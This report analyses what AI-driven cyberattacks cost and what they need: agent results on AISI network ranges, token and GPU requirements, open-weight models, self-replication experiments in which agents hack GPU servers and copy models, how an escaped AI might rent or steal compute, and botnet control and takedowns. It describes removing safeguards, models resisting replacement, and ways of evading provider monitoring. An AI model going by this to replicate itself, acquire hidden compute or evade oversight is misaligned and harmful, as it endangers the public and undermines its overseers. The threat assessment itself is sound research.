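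In July, AISI reported that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. That average of $0.85 per million tokens was below Anthropic's list prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, probably because providers discount text that a model has recently processed.

AISI has not published the cost of any run that finished The Last Ones. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus, so its runs probably cost about $425 each. A completed attack would then cost about $1,400 if three runs in ten succeed, or about $700 if six in ten do.

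### Zero Energy

By the end of the year, AISI had measured the cost of successful attacks on a harder network. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed its design.

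The network follows many standard defensive practices. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route, so an agent has to find a way through that the builders did not intend. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
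| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, but the median cost is a better guide to what an attacker should expect to pay.

Besides applying known techniques, both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its ranges before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

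GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, and at $168 per attempt, its cost per success would be about $215. A few unusually long runs could also make the average cost higher than the median, but neither correction changes the order of magnitude.

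These prices are further evidence against claim B, that running AI against many targets takes a lot of resources. At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost $168,000, not much more than the $146,294 that Conti budgeted for one month's wages. The cost of a completed attack also fell by nearly 90% between Mythos Preview's first completions of The Last Ones and GPT-6.2 Astra's results, even though the newer network was harder. Thesis9 reports that AISI cannot say exactly how much harder it was.

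### What the Zero Energy price leaves out

The $168 does not cover getting into the network from outside. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI judges that they started roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside and from inside separately.

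An attacker could buy that foothold from an access broker. Darkweb IQ reports an average price of $439 in 2026. At that price, access and tokens together would cost about $607, with nearly three quarters going to the broker. Access to a network as well protected as Zero Energy would probably cost more.

Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. This gave the models fewer ways to break in but a smaller network to navigate. They had no internet access during the test, whereas a real attacker could look things up and download tools. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

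AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which OpenAI's customers cannot normally do. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to bypass these safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Kassianik and colleagues tried to have models solve hacking challenges, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117.

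Refusals cost an attacker very little money, since all 117 attempts with Fable 5 cost $1.64 in total. But the attacker may lose the account, or have to use a less capable model that does not refuse.

Tests on real products also show that AI models still cannot compromise some targets. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses current software and hardware without planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the most difficult category. Its successful runs cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. Costs do not fall with every release, however. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows that GPT-5.6 Sol brought no such saving over its predecessor.

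A company network can be easier to attack than a single well-made product, because it contains many products and people make mistakes when connecting them. That may be why GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time but failed most of Irregular's harder challenges.

### Agents and people on the same tasks

RAND has compared AI agents directly with people. Its researchers first gave novices and more technical users capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. The participants had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, but almost never solved the harder challenges.

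Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*) then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Claude Code solved each in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process hung.

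Claude Code used newer models than the participants did and could run commands itself, so the study doesn't show how much each advantage contributed. This hardly matters to an attacker, because anyone who can install Claude Code gets both.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to a target. If real attackers' agents can do the same, a company that only partly cleans up after an intrusion will be cheaper to attack again.

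Solving an individual challenge can cost even less. Kassianik and colleagues tested models on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking-competition challenges. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of them at $1.16 per solved challenge, and DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86.4% at $1.45.

Even these figures overstate the cost per success. Kassianik and colleagues ran every challenge three times, then divided the total cost by the average number solved per round. Dividing the total by the number of successful attempts across all three rounds gives about $0.39 per success for GPT-5.5 and $0.48 for DeepSeek v4 Flash. These amounts cover only tokens, not the servers the agents used or the time people spent reviewing the results.

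The closest human equivalent to an AI agent breaking into a whole network is a penetration test, in which a company pays security professionals to break into its systems and report how they did it. The 20 hours of expert work in The Last Ones would cost $4,000 at a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, compared with roughly $1,400 for Mythos Preview in April. Nobody has published an estimate of how long Zero Energy would take a person, but $168 would pay for less than an hour of a tester's time at that rate.

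Criminals' labor is much cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost about $11 per hour of running time, almost exactly the average wage at Conti. A group that replaced its staff with agents hour for hour would save almost nothing, but it would get expert skill for the price of a low-paid employee.

### How live defenses change the price

Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or tried to stop the models. If defenders did stop some attempts, the cost per success would be $168 divided by the share that still succeeded. The attacker might also need new servers and domain names for each attempt, shown in the last column at a hypothetical cost of $500.

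| Chance of success | Cost per success, tokens only | Cost per success with new servers and domain names |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $168 | $668 |
| 50% | $336 | $1,336 |
| 10% | $1,680 | $6,680 |
| 1% | $16,800 | $66,800 |

Conti paid about $3,600 in wages per victim, though that covered everything from writing software to negotiating. If tokens were the only expense, agents would cost less per victim if they succeeded at least 5% of the time. If they also needed servers and domain names, they would have to succeed about 19% of the time.

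Even at a 1% success rate, each successful break-in would cost $66,800, about a fifth of the roughly $340,000 that Conti took in for each victim it listed. Good defenses could therefore make small companies unprofitable to attack without deterring a group that targets large ones. Being able to afford many failed attempts does not help a spy who needs to get into one particular network and may get only one try.

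Long attacks give defenders many chances to detect them. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and defenders have the same small chance of stopping it at each step. With a 2% chance per step, 52% of attempts would succeed. With a 5% chance, 19% would, and with a 10% chance, about 3% would. A security team can therefore miss nearly everything an agent does and still stop most attacks, if the team reacts quickly to what it does notice.

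In the closest published test against real monitoring, AISI had a leading model attack a staging copy of AISI's research platform. Crosley reports that the model found a five-step attack for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of its activity, while a more advanced monitor flagged some of it as unusual. One test is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it suggests that the quality of the monitoring matters a great deal.

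Breunig argues that defenders have to spend more tokens finding weaknesses in their systems than attackers spend exploiting them. Cheaper tokens help both sides, but perhaps not equally. Kassianik and colleagues found that raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge increased its success at hacking from 76.1% to 86.4%. When the model had to investigate records of past attacks, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

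That result suggests that a company cannot make up for poor detection just by giving its AI investigators a larger budget. It does not refute Breunig, who was writing about finding weaknesses in advance.

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on the day AISI published them, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's security standards. But it warns against reading the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

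The NCSC also thinks defenders could probably detect such attacks. They might not have long to react, given that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours. The agency advises organizations to take whatever they can off the internet and to patch the rest within hours.

### How far open-weight models trail

Attackers can avoid refusals and account bans by running an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

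How far GLM-5.2 trails closed models depends on the kind of task. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

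Open-weight models were also cheaper to run, at the prices their developers advertised:

| Model | 100 million tokens on a range | Per task that both models in a pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 (closed) | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | $0.28 |

Low prices matter most for tasks that a weaker model can already do. DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19 per run, so it would need to succeed only once in about 140 attempts to match GPT-6.2 Astra's $168. But it got less far than GLM-5.2 even on The Last Ones, and might never succeed.

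Less than a week after AISI published these results, Kimi K3, another open-weight model, finished The Last Ones in one of ten runs. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it jointly. If each run cost about as much as a GLM-5.2 run, a completed attack would have cost roughly $460, a third of the April estimate for Mythos Preview.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Crosley reports that CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models. On a public test of building exploits, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, nearly as many as Mythos Preview's 56. A related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, turned the public details of a fix for the Chrome browser into a working exploit for $20.40. This took the model eight hours and required 20 minutes of a researcher's attention.

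GLM-5.3's safeguards are only a minor obstacle. A team that had never tried to remove a model's safeguards removed GLM-5.3's for about $4,400, a one-time cost that would add $44 to each of 100 intrusions. Most attackers would not have to pay this, because several developers published versions of the model without safeguards within days of its release.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, open-weight models will match it between March and June 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach comparable cyber skills during 2027. The estimate based on the lag is uncertain because AISI measured the lag against models from before Mythos Preview and does not know whether open-weight developers will reproduce the larger jumps since then.

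## The computing hardware an AI attacker would need

Token prices measure an attack's computing needs only indirectly, because they also reflect the provider's profits, discounts and sometimes subsidies. An attacker who runs an open-weight model has to obtain chips to run it on. Converting tokens into chip time shows how much of the world's chip supply a large attack would use. This bears on claim B (that running AI against many targets takes a lot of resources) and claim C (that an AI with no willing provider would need its own data center).

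### From tokens to GPU-hours

For every token, a language model does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter it uses. The total work is therefore roughly:

**operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens**

Most large models use only a small share of their parameters, called the active parameters, to process any one token, so only these count toward the computation for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has about 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*).

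A run of 100 million tokens, AISI's larger budget on The Last Ones, needs 8 × 10^18 operations on a model with 40 billion active parameters. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but chips rarely reach their rated speed. At 30% of that speed, one H100 would finish the run in about 7.4 hours.

The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast the world's newest Nvidia chips could together run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. The estimates imply about 180 billion input and output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 65 billion for requests of 128,000. Long requests can therefore almost triple the chip time per token.

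Models also use chips less efficiently when writing than when reading. A model reads its input all at once, so a chip can fetch a parameter from memory and use it on thousands of tokens. When the model writes, it produces one token at a time and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each, so it is often idle until they arrive. Providers reduce this waste by serving many users together, because each pass through the parameters can then produce a token for every user. In Epoch AI's basic calculation, a rack of 72 chips needs about 870 simultaneous users to reach its full output. An attacker running a few agents on rented chips has fewer requests to process together and gets fewer tokens for the money.

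Agents write very little, which helps the attacker. In the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed, the median request contained 88,000 tokens of input and the median reply only 413. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) reports a lower average input of about 27,000 tokens, in sessions of up to 200 turns. The server has already processed most of that input in earlier steps, so if it caches the results, it only has to process the new input.

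In one test by Quilici and colleagues, the cache supplied about 92% of the input. At that rate, the chip would have to process only about 8.4 million tokens in a run of 100 million, including about 470,000 tokens of output. Even if it generated output a tenth as efficiently as it processed input, the run would take about one hour instead of seven.

Without a cache, actual chips can be much slower than the formula suggests. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* lists 255 output tokens a second for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, with eight tokens of input for each token of output. That is about 2,300 tokens a second in total, so 100 million would take 12 hours. A B200 is rated at roughly two and a half times the performance of an H100, so this is about 30 H100-hours. The test required 75 tokens a second for each user, and an attacker who accepted slower responses could process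 more tokens on the same chip.

| Assumptions | H100-hours for 100 million tokens | H100s for 1,000 agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cache supplies 92% of the input | 1 | 60 |
| No cache, chip at 30% of its rated speed | 7 | 480 |
| No cache, speed that SemiAnalysis measured | 30 | 2,000 |

The last column assumes that each run lasts 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The row with the lowest chip use seems the most realistic for a well-run service. Quilici and colleagues served 384 agent sessions at once on what appears to be a single eight-chip server, the equivalent of about 50 H100s per 1,000 agents. However, those sessions came from people using a coding assistant and included pauses that an autonomous hacking agent would not take.

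Prices also point to the low end. Two rented H100s cost $5 to $8 an hour, so seven H100-hours cost $18 to $30. At DeepSeek's advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost $1.19, which is enough to rent one H100 for less than half an hour. Unless DeepSeek was selling at a loss, its chips were far more efficient than the formula without a cache predicts.

The developers of the leading closed models do not publish how many active parameters those models have. A model with 400 billion active parameters would need about ten times as many chips as the table shows.

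### A thousand agents and the world's supply

Researchers usually count the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, weighting each chip by its rated speed relative to an H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The conversion is imperfect, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates an uncertainty of a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

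That uncertainty hardly matters, because even 2,000 H100s would be 1/6,000 of the lower figure, and 480 would be 1/25,000. The supply has also grown since then. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips equivalent to another 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

A thousand runs use 100 billion tokens. The Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's estimate could process that many in under two seconds, at the rate of 65 billion tokens a second for very long requests. Those chips were only about 40% of the world's supply.

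Claim B is therefore wrong for attacks on thousands of organizations. It starts to be true at around a million simultaneous agents, which would need about 480,000 H100s on the middle estimate. That is 3% of the chips running at the end of 2025 and about two thirds of the computing power in the largest AI data center that Epoch AI lists. Renting them for one round of attacks would cost $18 million to $30 million.

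The claim also fails if the AI uses more tokens per target. If each of a thousand runs used 50 times as many tokens, the largest increase that AISI and Irregular found useful, the total would be about 370,000 GPU-hours, or 15 days on 1,000 chips. This would cost around a million dollars, which might deter a criminal group but not a state.

A chip shortage would make attacks more expensive but would not prevent them. Epoch AI suggests that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, and chip rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. An increase of that size adds at most $9 to a $30 run.

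### Why most hijacked devices cannot run a model

Memory is a much tighter constraint than speed for an attacker who wants to use other people's devices. The chips have to hold all of a model's parameters in fast memory, including those that are inactive for a given token. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters at half a byte each, so it takes up 500 gigabytes.

The main study of how an AI attacker might obtain and run its own hardware comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Ee, Rosen and colleagues, in *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, put the size of large open-weight models at roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes. Ordinary malware is tens of thousands of times smaller:

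| Program or model | Size |
|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 0.5 MB |
| WannaCry | 3.6 MB |
| Volt Typhoon's malware | 6.25 MB |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, compressed | 20 GB |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 812 GB |

Some newer models are larger still. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Quilici and colleagues found that it does not fit on a single B200 server.

The cameras, routers and TV boxes in the largest botnets have far too little memory to run a capable model, so a program on them would have to call a model running elsewhere. Ee and colleagues expect AI attackers to use remote models inside victims' networks too. The number of chips the attacker needs then depends on how many agents are working at once, rather than on how many devices the botnet contains.

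Smaller models may eventually reduce the amount of memory an attacker needs. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, or train a small model to imitate a large one. According to Ee and colleagues, models that run on a single gaming GPU have typically matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. A model of 1 to 10 billion parameters could fit on many laptops and make decisions without contacting the attacker. However, it would contain less knowledge than a large model, and its memory and processor use could reveal its presence. Some attackers might also hesitate to leave a model where defenders could capture and study it.

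An attacker could also split a large model across many hijacked computers. Data centers routinely split models across chips, but those chips exchange data over extremely fast connections. Suppose that 20 gaming PCs each held a twentieth of a model and that every handover over the internet took 50 milliseconds. Each token of output would take a second, so the 470,000 output tokens in the earlier example would take more than five days. Each PC could serve other agents while waiting for its turn, but any one attack would be slow, and it would stall whenever somebody switched off one of the computers. Ee and colleagues found only limited theoretical work on using botnets for AI.

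### Experiments in which AI copies itself

Servers with powerful GPUs are a more promising target. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could break into such a server and set up a working model there. The agent had to gain control of the machine, transfer the model and its supporting software, start the copy and check that it responded.

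| Agent | Model it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, on two H100s | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, on one A100 | Itself | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused, which were common for some models. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 times. Progress was rapid. Opus 4, released only nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 6% of runs. The smaller Qwen model did better than the larger one on an older, cheaper chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

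Opus and GPT could not copy themselves because their weights are on their developers' servers, so they installed a weaker model instead. To spread, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights and then find machines large enough to run them. These obstacles support Jeff Watkins's doubts about a model as powerful as Mythos, but his argument doesn't apply to smaller open-weight models.

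In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It received one instruction at the start, and each copy then attacked the next machine without human help. Spreading to all three machines took 2 hours and 41 minutes, less than an hour for each.

Under the growth equation for worms, if every copy made one attempt an hour and a third succeeded, the number of copies would double about every two hours and reach a thousand within a day. Later copies may succeed less often. When Air and colleagues started Qwen3.5-122B from machines that earlier agents had set up, it succeeded in only 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. At those rates, reaching a thousand copies would take three to five days. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure from the security company Mandiant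 that Air and colleagues cite.

The weakest part of the comparison is its assumption that suitable targets are plentiful. The researchers supplied every target and gave each one enough GPU memory, an easily exploited flaw and no defenses. Only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones would probably be the main bottleneck. An AI worm limited to GPU servers would run out of targets after far fewer infections than Slammer did.

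The model's size also slows copying. Moving 119 gigabytes in an hour takes a steady connection of about 260 megabits per second, which is normal in a data center. From a home that can upload 20 megabits per second, the transfer would take 13 hours. But in a minority of runs, the agents noticed that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting it. So open-weight models are easier to spread than their size implies, as long as public copies stay online.

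### Where the chips could come from

An attacker does not have to own any chips, and most of the alternatives cost little:

| Source | Quantity | Price | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with an AI company | As much as the account's limits allow | Published token prices | The company can read requests, refuse them and close the account |
| Chips from a large cloud provider | Very large | About $2.50 to $4 per H100-hour | Identity checks, quotas and fraud controls |
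| Chips from small online marketplaces | Hundreds of H100s at one company | Varies | Small supply |
| Stolen or illegally resold accounts | Depends on the victim, potentially very large | Little or nothing beyond the break-in or resale price | Access ends when the owner or provider notices |
| Hijacked machines with GPUs | A small fraction of servers, plus gaming PCs | Little beyond the break-in | Mixed hardware, unreliable access |
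| Chips the attacker buys | Limited by money and staff | About $25,000 per H100 | Needs a building, electricity and people |

Ee and colleagues think renting chips on demand and stealing cloud accounts are probably the easiest ways for an autonomous AI to get computing power. Criminals have long used stolen accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense, and they now steal access to AI models in the same way, a practice security companies call "LLMjacking". Universities and national laboratories may be attractive targets because they have many chips and their security is often weaker than that of commercial providers.

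The sources at the top of the table are the most plentiful, but someone else can switch them off. Purchased chips are the hardest to take away, but buying them is the most likely to attract attention. The attacker would need people to install them, and those people could steal the equipment, blackmail the attacker or go to the police.

For a human attacker, these weaknesses are mostly an inconvenience. A criminal who loses an account can open, buy or steal another, and a state can use its own chips. An AI acting alone would have to solve the same problems without a legal identity or a body, and it would stop running if it lost every source of computing power at once.

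### Whether an escaped AI would need a data center

Ee and colleagues estimate that an AI able to run whole cyber campaigns would at first need tens to hundreds of H100 GPUs, plus tens to hundreds of virtual machines for its agents to work from. They assume a model with 1 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, so a smaller model would need less.

A hundred H100s fit in about 13 servers and would support around 200 agents on the middle estimate above, or well over a thousand with good caching. Renting them would cost $180,000 to $290,000 a month, somewhat more than Conti budgeted for wages. Buying them would cost about $2.5 million. Epoch AI lists each chip at 700 watts, so the chips would draw 70 kilowatts, and perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment. The largest known AI data center draws about 8,000 times as much.

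Claim C is therefore wrong as stated. An escaped AI would need power and infrastructure, as Mueller said, but it would not need its own data center. Even if it needed a thousand chips, it could rent or steal capacity in existing data centers.

An AI with no willing provider would need continuous access to data center chips, which current agents have not shown they can secure on their own. Ee and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which agents could set up cloud servers but failed every identity check. They consider it challenging, though not impossible, for an agent to obtain its own infrastructure by any of the available routes. An AI already working for criminals might divert part of its earnings to pay for chips that its operators do not know about.

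There is also little evidence so far that AI systems try to replicate themselves unprompted. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025, although success rates when testers asked for self-replication had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Other experiments have produced spontaneous attempts, but usually in situations designed to provoke them, for example by telling the model that a new one would replace it.

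METR's 2024 view that there is no decisive barrier now looks stronger, because agents have since completed the hacking and copying steps. The remaining difficulties are obtaining chips without a human accomplice and keeping them once people start looking.

### How far providers can act as a brake

AI companies are in the best position to stop an attack, because they can read what an agent is doing and closing an account stops every agent that depends on it. How quickly they close accounts greatly affects the attacker's costs. Suppose a replacement account costs $50. If the company closes each account after two hours, a 15-hour attack needs eight accounts, which adds $400, more than twice GPT-6.2 Astra's median token cost on Zero Energy. If accounts last a week, the attack needs one account, which adds only $50.

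A cloud provider that only rents out chips can see who pays, how heavily the chips are used and how much data moves, but not necessarily what the model is writing. Air and colleagues point out that large file transfers and busy GPUs are routine in companies that use AI, and that the agents in their study copied and configured models in many different ways. A sudden jump in one customer's usage is easier to spot, particularly on a stolen account whose owner normally uses few chips. But an attacker with many accounts can treat each one as disposable.

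A few large companies could impose checks on much of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owned about a quarter of it at the end of 2025. Monitoring by the leading AI developers would cover less, since Epoch AI estimates that the top five used under half of the world's AI chips. Many of the remaining chips run recommendation systems or models from smaller companies, and some run open-weight models for anyone who pays.

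AI companies cannot monitor open-weight models that attackers run themselves, but those models are less capable. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best one was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills, close to the upper end of AISI's earlier range. As long as that gap persists, monitoring by AI companies can delay widespread misuse of each new level of ability by about half a year. After that, cloud providers still have some chance to intervene, because the largest open-weight models need servers that few people own, but they have no such chance with models that fit on a single gaming GPU.

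## Coordination and concealment across many targets

A thousand hacking agents would use only a tiny share of the world's chips, but people or software must also coordinate them and keep defenders from noticing. More targets mean more work sending instructions, sorting stolen data, replacing servers that defenders block, and keeping parts of the operation from interfering with each other.

Directing many machines takes very little effort when they all do the same thing. One botnet command can direct thousands of devices, and more than 200,000 attack commands went out through the Aisuru botnet, according to court documents cited by the Justice Department. Intrusions into companies differ, so each needs its own instructions. The ransomware group Conti employed managers to give them.

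Sorting stolen data by hand is expensive. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a million tokens of text, about 750,000 words, from one victim. At Conti's average wage of $11 an hour, that would cost $550. Opus 4.6 could read the same text for $5 at list price.

Servers are cheap. Emotet was a botnet whose owners rented out access to infected computers. They spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure over two years, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021). Police took down at least 700 servers, so if the group typically ran that many, each cost about $30 a month. The Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that Emotet infected more than 1.6 million computers, so the infrastructure cost roughly 30 cents per infected computer.

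Attackers who choose targets without consulting each other can pick the same ones. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that after researchers published the flaw Kimwolf used to spread, several other botnets copied its method and competed for the same devices. If 1,000 agents each picked a target at random from a list of 1,000 companies, about 370 companies would get no agent and about 260 would get two or more. A shared list of assignments prevents this, but the agents need a way to read and update it.

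### Central, peer-to-peer and distributed control

In a centrally controlled botnet, every infected machine contacts one server, or a small group of them, for instructions. This design is simple to build, and commands reach every machine quickly. But defenders can cut off the whole botnet at once by seizing or blocking the servers.

In a peer-to-peer botnet, each machine keeps a list of neighbors and exchanges commands with them, so there is no central server to seize. *SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) examined all eleven such botnets then active. The operators signed their commands with a secret cryptographic key, which kept anyone else from issuing new ones.

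The botnets' weak point is the list of neighbors that each infected machine keeps. A machine cannot verify who its neighbors are, so defenders can pose as infected machines and try to replace the real entries with their own servers, a technique called sinkholing. Sality, one of the botnets in the study, made this harder because each machine rated its neighbors and kept the reliable ones. Machines in another, GameOver Zeus, blocked addresses that contacted them too often. After a week without updates, they could also look for new neighbors through 1,000 backup web addresses that changed every week.

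Peer-to-peer control takes more programming than central control, and commands spread more slowly. If the number of machines with a new command doubled every half hour, the command would take about ten hours to reach a million machines.

Under fully distributed control, nobody sends commands after launch. Slammer worked this way, and its copies slowed each other down by competing for overloaded connections. NotPetya's creators could not stop it from spreading to Russia. AI agents could do better, because each one could adapt its plan and share information with others. But the operator would still have trouble correcting a mistake that hundreds of agents had already copied.

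| Control | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Central | A few servers and simple software | Defenders seize or block the servers |
| Peer-to-peer | Complex software and slower commands | Defenders join the network and redirect the machines |
| Fully distributed | A capable model for every agent, and loss of control for the operator | Agents collide, repeat mistakes or carry on when the operator wants them to stop |

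Distributed agents still have a central weakness if they all depend on one account with an AI company.

### How long takedowns last

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords from an estimated 500,000 to 1 million infected computers. Rossow and colleagues had concluded that disrupting it would require attacking its peer-to-peer network and getting several organizations that manage web addresses to cooperate, before the operation against it began on May 30, 2014. The Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* lists 15 companies and security groups and police from more than ten countries. US courts also had to authorize redirecting infected machines. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes months of technical analysis, legal work and investigation before the operation.

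Within weeks of the Gameover Zeus disruption, all or nearly all of the active machines were out of the criminals' control, and the number of infected computers had fallen by 31%, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*.

About five weeks after the takedown, a simpler variant appeared without the peer-to-peer network. *New GameoverZeuS Variant Found In The Wild* (Peters, 2014) notes that it was unclear whether the same criminals ran it. Researchers saw the variant on 12,353 internet addresses in three weeks, according to Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet*. That is 1% to 3% of the original botnet's size, although the researchers were monitoring only some of the web addresses the variant used.

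The Emotet botnet recovered from an international takedown. Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities from eight countries took control of its servers in January 2021, after investigators had spent nearly two years mapping them. In April, police used that control to uninstall Emotet from infected computers worldwide. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that Emotet was back almost ten months after the takedown. Its operators had help from another botnet, TrickBot, which installed a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled.

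Security Affairs reported that researchers counted about 200 control servers in the four months after Emotet's return, compared with more than 300 in a single month of 2019. By early March 2022, an average of 77 were active each day. At $30 a month each, those would have cost about $2,300 a month, far less than the police investigation must have cost.

The most recent case is Sality, a botnet that authorities and security companies disrupted in 2026. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, attributes its long life to the peer-to-peer design it had used since 2008. According to the Justice Department, the takedown combined sinkholing with the seizure of web addresses. It is too early to know whether the takedown will last.

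Botnets survive partly because of resilient design, but also because police and researchers have limited time and each takedown takes a lot of it. Rossow and colleagues found that ZeroAccess, one of the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets in their study, would have been fairly easy to sinkhole. AI agents could add to investigators' work by automatically rebuilding a botnet's servers, but they could also help investigators map the next botnet.

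### Servers and relays behind state groups

States use many servers even when they have few victims. In 2013 the security company Mandiant exposed APT1, a Chinese military hacking unit that had stolen data from at least 141 organizations, and estimated that it ran roughly 1,000 control servers. The Emotet botnet controlled more than a million computers with fewer servers. Using the same server against many victims makes it easier for defenders to connect the intrusions, so the number of servers depends on the need for secrecy as well as the amount of traffic.

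States also relay their traffic through hijacked home routers. Volt Typhoon used hundreds in the United States so that its connections to American companies seemed to come from American households. Old routers are easy to take over, but their owners restart or replace them, so the operators have to keep finding more.

Shared platforms reduce this work, because one team can maintain the relays for many operations, but they also give the authorities a better target. In August 2026, the US government seized web addresses belonging to QScan and QTRouter, two complementary platforms that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against critical infrastructure and other sensitive networks, according to the Justice Department (2026). However, spies who lose a relay network but still have stolen passwords can get back into the victims' networks through other relays.

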